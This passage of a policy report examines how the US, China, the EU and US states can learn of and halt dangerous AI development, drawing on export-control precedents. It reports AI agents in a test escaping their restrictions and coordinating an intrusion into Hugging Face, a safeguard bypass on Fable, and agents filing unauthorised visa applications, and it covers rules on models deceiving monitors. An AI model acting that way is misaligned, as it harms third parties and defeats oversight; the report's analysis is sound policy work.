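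Swarm ignored a direct refusal from the FCC, which learned of the launch only afterwards. The refusal did not stop the launch even though an American company had arranged the satellites' place on the rocket. Nobody could bring the satellites back, but they caused no known damage, and radar operators could track them after all.

In March the FCC suspended its approval for Swarm's next satellites. It also found unauthorised radio tests on the ground, and in December Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer supervision. One commissioner, Michael O'Rielly, thought the amount was probably too small to deter other companies, but expected the bad publicity to do so. Swarm raised about $25 million from investors a few weeks later, so the payment was less than 4 per cent of its new funds. The delay to its next satellites may have mattered more to Swarm, because a satellite company can't earn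 anything without a licence. The FCC later allowed it to launch 150 satellites.

No foreign government had threatened the United States over Swarm, and American authorities had their own reasons to protect satellites from collisions. The case is therefore evidence about whether a government can control an operator, but weak evidence about what makes a government want to. The FCC could penalise Swarm for a launch in India because the company and its investors were in California and its business depended on American permission.

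### Exposure before action

The amount of foreign pressure varied across the cases, but in each one a government or its regulator responded to a failure that had already occurred.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Toshiba Machine | Informant's letter, American pressure and press reports | 21 months from letter to new law | Higher penalties, more licensing staff, company control programmes | Exporters became cautious; machines already in Leningrad |
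| Norway: Kongsberg | American complaint | 11 months from complaint to new law | Police investigation, closure of trading company, export law | Police found over 100 illegal exports |
| West Germany: Imhausen-Chemie | American complaint and press reports | Three years from press reports to final reforms | Prosecution and wider export controls | Owner imprisoned; plant already built |
| Thailand: banks | FATF listing | Three years from listing to new law | Law against terrorist financing | Removal from the list |
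| United States: Swarm | Launch after the FCC's refusal | 11 months from launch to settlement | $900,000 payment and closer supervision | Company stayed in business under licence |

Governments acted fastest when the foreign threat endangered much more than the company's business was worth to the country. Japan had far more to lose in American trade than it could gain by selling machines to the Soviet Union. Norway wanted to protect its alliance with the United States and Kongsberg's military contracts there. West Germany had similar reasons to satisfy Washington, but stricter controls would have affected a much larger export industry, and the government took longer to make reforms.

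The companies also depended on permission or services that authorities at home could withhold. Exporters needed licences, banks needed regulators whom foreign banks trusted, and Swarm needed radio frequencies. Authorities could therefore change the companies' behaviour without proving every violation in court. Large fines mattered less, as Toshiba Machine's $16,000 fine suggests.

The governments' main weakness was believing what companies told them. MITI had a licensing system before 1987, and Norway's trade ministry had Kongsberg's applications on file, but neither could tell that the papers were false. An informant or foreign intelligence then supplied the missing facts, and newspaper coverage made the matter too embarrassing to ignore. The effect of the new evidence is hard to separate from that of the publicity. Well-known cases also make regulators look less effective than they are,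 because stopping an illegal sale rarely makes the news.

The delays would matter more for an AI system that could do irreversible harm. Japan's reforms could prevent another sale of milling machines, but they could not recover the four already in Leningrad. If governments improve their supervision of AI developers only after a crossing becomes public, foreign pressure may prevent a second crossing but not the first.

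## What governments can know about their AI developers and order them to do

Japan and Norway required licences for sensitive exports in the 1980s, and their officials still believed false documents. AI developers need no licence to train a model in the United States, China or the European Union, so officials there often have no documents to check. A government's capacity to control its AI developers depends on early knowledge of dangerous work, legal power to act on it, and staff who can judge technical evidence. In December 2026, the United States, China and the European Union each had different parts of this capacity.

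### Who finds out first

Companies rather than governments discovered the best-known breaches of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. Around 1,200 of its agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement by then, so investigators knew about the crime before they had a suspect.

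Other breaches took much longer to come out. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security company executive, puts the delay at 72 days for Anthropic and about four months for Google. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and its own security staff had not recorded the breach for up to 55 of those days.

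Reporting deadlines usually run from the date the developer discovers the incident. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have sent its email about two weeks earlier, but only closer monitoring inside the company could have shortened the two months before discovery.

A government with full access to a developer's records would still have to sort through them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these probably harmed nobody outside the company, and finding the few that matter takes people who understand both the models and the tests.

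Large training runs are easier to notice than a stray agent, because they occupy big data centres for weeks or months. But a building's electricity use doesn't show what its chips are computing. A 2023 order by President Biden required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and his own order on frontier models relies on developers to volunteer.

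### California's reporting threshold

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law matters beyond California because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

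The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

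*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the Hugging Face breach. The breach injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the rule on deception could cover it. The agents had escaped their restrictions, but public information did not show whether they had tried to hide this or had only used every means of solving the task. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was a greater risk of catastrophe, because the intrusion fell far short of causing mass death or injury.

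Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. In separate guidance for AI companies' technical staff, the Institute for Law & AI concludes more firmly that the breach was likely not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

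OpenAI announced its part in the attack anyway, on 21 July. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, and a developer has less reason to disclose an attack that its victim hasn't noticed. Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the law, the duty to report depends on facts that officials may be unable to establish until they have the report, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether the danger has grown. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever a model shows unexpected or advanced dangerous abilities, or when safety controls fail, even if nobody has been hurt.

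The reports can be very short. SB 53 requires them to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. To judge the Hugging Face breach, officials would need to know how strong the isolated test environment was, what instructions the agents received, how OpenAI detected the attack, and whether anything similar had happened before. The law does not entitle them to the logs that would contain this information.

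Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This could give officials a warning before a crossing. But a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report, and SB 53 does not say what an assessment must examine. The law also sets no safety standard. According to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

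SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This protection may be more useful than the reporting rule, since informants can expose what officials miss, as in the Toshiba case.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside all three laws. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An audit could reveal weak controls before they fail.

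Developers send these reports to California's government, but a foreign state would direct its threats at the federal government. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal use of its models. A president could therefore face a foreign demand about an American developer while a state office with no authority to act held the relevant warning.

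### What Washington asks of developers

The federal government relies on developers' cooperation. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

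The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. The order also created new work without providing new funding. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the scheme deals with these problems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

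Government testing may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing one of the models involved, before any release. If government testers first see a model 30 days before it goes to partners, the most dangerous internal runs may already be over.

On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards institute), NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity agency) published guidance that deals directly with these internal runs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies advise developers to let agents reach only an approved list of network addresses, and to put decoys in the test environment that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. They also recommend resuming work after an incident only once staff have checked that monitoring and shutdown systems function.

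The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. The definition doesn't require a death or deception by the agent, so the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach would both seem to count. The guidance also covers near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. If developers followed the guidance, the federal government would learn far more than California does. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says this sharing is voluntary, apart from any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents.

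The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to receive the results. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January.

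The auditors' findings go to the company's board, and the Accord gives the government no right to see them. The audits could still help a later investigation, because they will produce records that a prosecutor or a congressional committee can demand. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn several of the Accord's ideas into law, according to Crowell & Moring.

### What American officials can stop

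The federal government has more power to halt a model than to inspect one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce used a type of letter that immediately requires a company to get an export licence, without public notice or consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

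The government said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could enable cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Export law covers technology that someone sends abroad or releases to a foreigner, but a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, although the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

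In an emergency, a government can get a developer to comply even when its legal authority is doubtful. Anthropic obeyed the order before a court had ruled on it, and a court might take months to decide whether the company had to. But a control on foreign access would not by itself stop a developer from training a model or running it internally with American staff. Commerce could also bar the company's foreign researchers from the model, which Rozenshtein thinks might exclude some of the people needed to fix it. The order would therefore have been a poor tool against the July attack, which began in an internal test.

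Criminal law has a different gap because the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, as Mondaq points out. The June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but American prosecutors would face the same difficulty as Australian ones. A negligence claim may fit better, because OpenAI chose to switch off safety filters and run models with offensive skills in an environment that could not contain them. Such a claim would help a victim recover money afterwards, but it would not let officials stop the next run.

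The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from companies and go to court if they refuse. One of its officials told Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can fine one that breaks an earlier settlement. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a settlement from 2012. If the current investigation ends in settlements that require better control of AI agents, the FTC could seek large fines from developers that later break them. Its authority covers harm to consumers and competitors, so an AI red line agreed between governments would not automatically fall within it.

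### The people who would have to judge

The federal body with the most relevant expertise is a small centre within NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, puts its funding at $10 million a year. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for 25 specialists, with nothing left for computers.

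The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on models, and two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

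In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

Money alone won't give regulators a way to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told AP that older methods check only the final result. If an agent was asked to book a flight, the tester checks that the booking exists. To find any serious mistake the agent made along the way, the tester would have to read every step. A regulator investigating an agent that made thousands of requests to a foreign server would have to do the same.

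A government can be skilled at testing AI models without having legal power over their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget and has tested many leading models, but developers give it access by agreement, and it cannot order any of them to stop.

### China's filing system

China regulates AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Officials can also demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and the company must assist them.

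The assessments focus on content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, such as threats to national unity, discrimination, and breaches of privacy. The company must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The regulator can learn a good deal from this about what a chatbot will say on political subjects, but not whether an agent could escape from a test environment.

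The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so the filing system doesn't cover internal training runs or tests. The American scheme for models nearing release doesn't cover them either. Since November 2025, separate rules have required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. But these rules concern harm to networks and data, so they might not cover a Chinese agent that entered a foreign website without damaging anything in China.

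Chinese officials recognise more extreme dangers. A governance framework that a national standards committee and other bodies published in September 2025 discusses AI systems escaping human control. The framework is guidance and does not require anyone to stop a training run. China also formed a network of research institutions in 2025 to represent it in international discussions on AI safety. The network advises and does research but is not a regulator.

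The Chinese government has more power over domestic companies than its formal rules give it. The Communist Party has branches inside large private firms. In 2021 an investment fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Officials have also disrupted companies' business with little warning. In November 2020 they suspended the financial company Ant Group's share offering, then expected to be the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi shortly after it listed in New York, and a year later they fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).

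The Chinese leadership could therefore stop an AI laboratory very quickly, but it might not know that it needed to. A party branch or a government director can report what managers discuss, but an AI agent can cross a line without any manager knowing. Staff who have seen the state punish companies severely may also hesitate to tell it about an accident.

### The EU's powers since August

The EU has the clearest legal right to examine frontier models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or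 learning that it will, so officials may hear about a large model before training ends.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate its model, either directly or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can require access through the provider's software interface or to the source code. If it finds a problem, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses any of these requests, or supplies misleading information, can be fined as heavily as one that breaks the main rules. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can send a minimal report and keep the logs.

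Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. As in California, these incidents are defined by serious harm, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that sets deadlines for the reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers can dispute whether that exemption covers a failed internal test.

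Reporting has been patchy. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* attributes this partly to uncertainty about the scope of the duty. The Institute wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

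The Commission's powers remain largely untested, because four months is little time to take a contested case from a first request to a fine. The Act also allows the Commission to begin with a structured dialogue, which need not become public. The AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the law. The office can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert it to a model they consider dangerous.

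### Companies at home and companies abroad

Most of the developers the EU regulates are American, and it is the home government of only a few with large models, chiefly Mistral in Paris. Like Australia, the Commission can close its own market to OpenAI but has no authority over the company's American offices and data centres. If a developer keeps a dangerous model for internal use, the Commission may have nothing to order off the European market.

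Chinese regulators have even less power over the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so China has no service to suspend. The American government can slow Chinese developers' work by restricting chip sales to them, but it cannot make them hand over their records or stop a particular training run.

Market bans are weaker still when a developer publishes its model's weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but anyone in Italy could still download the underlying model and run it. Only the Chinese government could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing the weights.

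Even a state with good regulators may therefore have to press the developer's home government, though its regulators can still give that government information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. The AI Office could thus tell the US government about incidents at American companies that no federal law had required them to report.

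### Fines and the size of the company

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

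For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of that turnover. The attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations to match the European fine.

Even the larger sum is a modest deterrent. In the earlier example, a precaution cost $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a crossing by six percentage points. If every crossing brought a $600 million fine, the precaution would save the developer an expected $36 million a year (0.06 × $600 million). With a $1 million fine, it would save $60,000. In practice, neither fine would be certain. SB 53 penalises developers for failing to publish required documents, report truthfully or follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that met all these requirements could cross a red line without being fined.

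Fines work better at forcing companies to disclose information. A developer can't hide its refusal when the Commission requests a model, so it has to weigh a likely fine of up to $600 million against whatever the evaluation might reveal. Under SB 53, a developer that conceals an incident may never be caught, and risks a fine of only $1 million if it is.

Losing a market for long enough costs a developer more than a fine. If the same developer earns a quarter of its turnover, $5 billion a year, in Europe, a withdrawal of just over six weeks would cost it $600 million in sales. The American order against Anthropic affected customers everywhere, so a long suspension of that kind could cost a developer far more than any penalty in these laws.

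China's fines are also small. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, caps fines for the worst failures to protect networks at 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Fines under the personal data law can be larger, up to 5 per cent of turnover, which is how Didi's could exceed a billion dollars. An order to close is a greater danger to a Chinese developer than a fine.

| Jurisdiction | Power to inspect | Power to halt | Maximum penalty | Staff |
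|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general right to enter or test; voluntary access before release; FTC can demand documents | Export letter can cut off foreign access; legal basis disputed | None specific to frontier safety | CAISSI: $10 million a year, no permanent head |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk; no right to logs | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
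| New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | None in the RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China | Assessment of public services; informal access to companies through party and state | Can suspend a service or company quickly | 10 million yuan for network security; 5 per cent of turnover for personal data | Internet regulator with provincial offices, focused on content |
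| European Union | Documents, model access and source code | Can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office: more than 125 people in 2025, only some of them on safety |
| United Kingdom | By agreement with developers | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | AI Security Institute: about eight times CAISSI's budget |

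## Whether governments want to press their AI developers, and how developers respond

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's newest models off the market within hours, and the Chinese government has halted technology companies' plans just as quickly. Neither government is known to have done this because another state asked. Governments have to weigh foreign pressure against what they already want from their AI industries, and a company under pressure may lobby, say less or move instead of obeying.

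### What restraint would cost

In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips, and they later raised their plans. The original $650 billion is about 2 per cent of American GDP, although the companies spend part of it abroad. If a safety rule delayed a tenth of this spending, or $65 billion, the economy would lose less than that because investors would find other uses for some of the money. But the loss could easily exceed the $5 billion a year that discouraged the low-will government in the earlier model.

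The American government may also acquire a stake in the AI industry. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in June President Trump raised the idea of public shareholdings in the leading laboratories, and that the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. As a shareholder, the government might learn more about a laboratory's plans, but it would lose money by slowing those plans.

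Rivalry with China makes restraint look futile as well as expensive. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, says his argument might change if China agreed to cooperate. In November, however, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If officials see the lead as a defence, they will regard slowing an American laboratory as a security risk.

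The armed forces and intelligence agencies want the same models that worry other countries. The Cairo Review notes that press reports in June suggested the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A foreign government that asked Washington to restrain such a model would be asking it to give up a means of spying on its main rival.

AI companies also spend heavily on politics, though they don't all want the same thing. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Technology companies opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the Center for American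 Progress, the administration reportedly considered such restrictions but has taken no action and has exempted these models from its testing framework.

Lobbying has achieved less when officials feared an attack. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fought the first version of the June order on frontier models. According to *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on the growing role of the security agencies, he won only a short delay and a shorter review period. Leicht thinks the real decisions come from officials frightened by what the models can do, such as Bessent, whom small banks had approached about cyberattacks.

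China's leaders also depend on private companies for growth. An August 2025 government plan targets more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could seize a leading laboratory but would risk losing the engineers and the freedom to experiment that made it useful.

The Chinese Communist Party has one strong reason for restraint in AI development, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. But the Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders expect such a disaster to come from an American laboratory rushing out a model, and that they believe their own companies are under control. If so, they have more reason to press Washington than to press Chinese developers.

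### Defending companies against foreign pressure

A threatened government can defend its AI developer against the foreign state, often with a counter-threat, instead of pressing the developer. This response is called deflection. In the earlier model, the rule saved the government $1.2 billion a year and cost it $300 million. If a counter-threat cut the chance of the $40 billion penalty from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the rule would save only $240 million a year (0.06 × 0.10 × $40 billion). That is less than it costs, so the government would drop the rule and the developer would face no pressure.

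The United States has often defended its technology companies in this way. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million that December for breaking its rules on online platforms. Eleven days later the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the platform rules, from entering the country.

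Such threats sometimes work. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has kept its platform and AI laws, although it has delayed parts of the AI Act. European companies had also asked for that delay, so American pressure can't be the only reason for it.

Australia has been more stubborn. Its ban on social media for children under 16 and its plans to make platforms help pay for news angered the Trump administration. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), American officials condemned as "censorship" another plan that would make companies responsible for users' safety and let people opt out of algorithms. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law at Queensland University of Technology, doubted that Australian ministers expected retaliation over AI, but thought that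 if they did, they had decided public concern at home mattered more.

These disputes concerned taxes, online content and market power. American officials have been less protective over hacking, partly because their own agencies were among the victims. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October that developers must answer for products that break into government or private websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was responding partly to Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. American officials may therefore be less likely to deflect a foreign state's complaint about a kind of harm that Americans have also suffered.

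China has used a version of the same defence. Shortly before AI talks with the United States in September 2026, China's state broadcaster published a commentary that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The broadcaster called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", and asked why Washington did not investigate its own companies before demanding limits on Chinese ones. A government that suspects a safety demand is meant to hold back its industry has an easy reason to refuse it. The Cairo Review argues that American laboratories encourage this suspicion when they call for both strict safety rules and a decisive lead over China.

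### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has been willing to punish a developer when it wanted something from that developer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which was already using its Claude models under a special policy for government customers. That September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* in The Vanguard USA.

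The department wanted both bans removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted the military's right to make operational decisions but thought current AI systems too unreliable for autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Officials had traditionally used that label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department, which began removing it from its own systems.

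Anthropic challenged both designations in court. A judge in California struck down one in August, finding that the department had punished the company for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, and that the law depends on what a company does, not its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

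On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when the legal commentator Samuel Morse predicted that it would agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

After months of pressure, Anthropic had still not removed the two bans. It could afford to refuse because most of its customers were outside the defence industry, and the appeals court's ruling did not stop other federal agencies from buying Claude. The department also had reasons not to go further. If the reports about Mythos were right, its own National Security Agency was relying on an Anthropic model three months after Hegseth declared the company a risk.

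The dispute shows that the US government is very willing to press a developer, but it used that pressure against the company's own safety limits. If other states declared a red line around fully autonomous weapons and threatened the United States over it, the American government would face foreign pressure to enforce a ban it had punished a developer for keeping. The appeals court's broad reading of the law might also let a later administration that wanted restraint exclude a reckless developer from defence work, though this would matter only to developers who wanted such work.

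### China's campaign of 2020 to 2022

China's campaign against its technology companies began after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Officials stopped Ant's share offering within two weeks, and over the next two years they extended the campaign to much of the industry. They wanted to limit financial risk and the largest companies' market power, keep sensitive data away from foreign governments, and show that the Communist Party had authority over rich entrepreneurs.

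In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. It fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan that October. In July 2021 new rules barred companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, and New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 staff. In August the government limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

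The Chinese companies hardly resisted government pressure. Alibaba accepted its fine and thanked the government for regulating it. Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social projects after Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity". Didi delisted from the New York Stock Exchange in 2022. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to sue the US government and win one of its cases.

The campaign helped erase more than $1 trillion from the companies' market value, so Chinese leaders were willing to accept large losses for aims they had chosen themselves. They softened the campaign in the spring of 2022, when the economy was struggling under pandemic lockdowns, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a public meeting to encourage private business. A foreign state can't expect Beijing to accept similar losses over a red line that Beijing considers someone else's concern,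 particularly now that China wants AI to support growth.

### Washington after the breaches

The AI industry's position changed in the summer of 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI called for a slower pace, and OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules.

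Such statements should make regulation politically easier, since politicians would be imposing something the largest companies say they want. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so the companies have a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, which would remove much of that risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a lasting pause of its own at the time. This fits that explanation, but it also fits a more cynical one, that the companies risk little by asking for an agreement nobody expects soon.

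Trump has not accepted the case for slowing down. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed careful handling. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

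His administration has nevertheless begun to set up oversight. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put Clayton in charge. Its report and recommendations are due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The report must also cover the dangers of excessive regulation.

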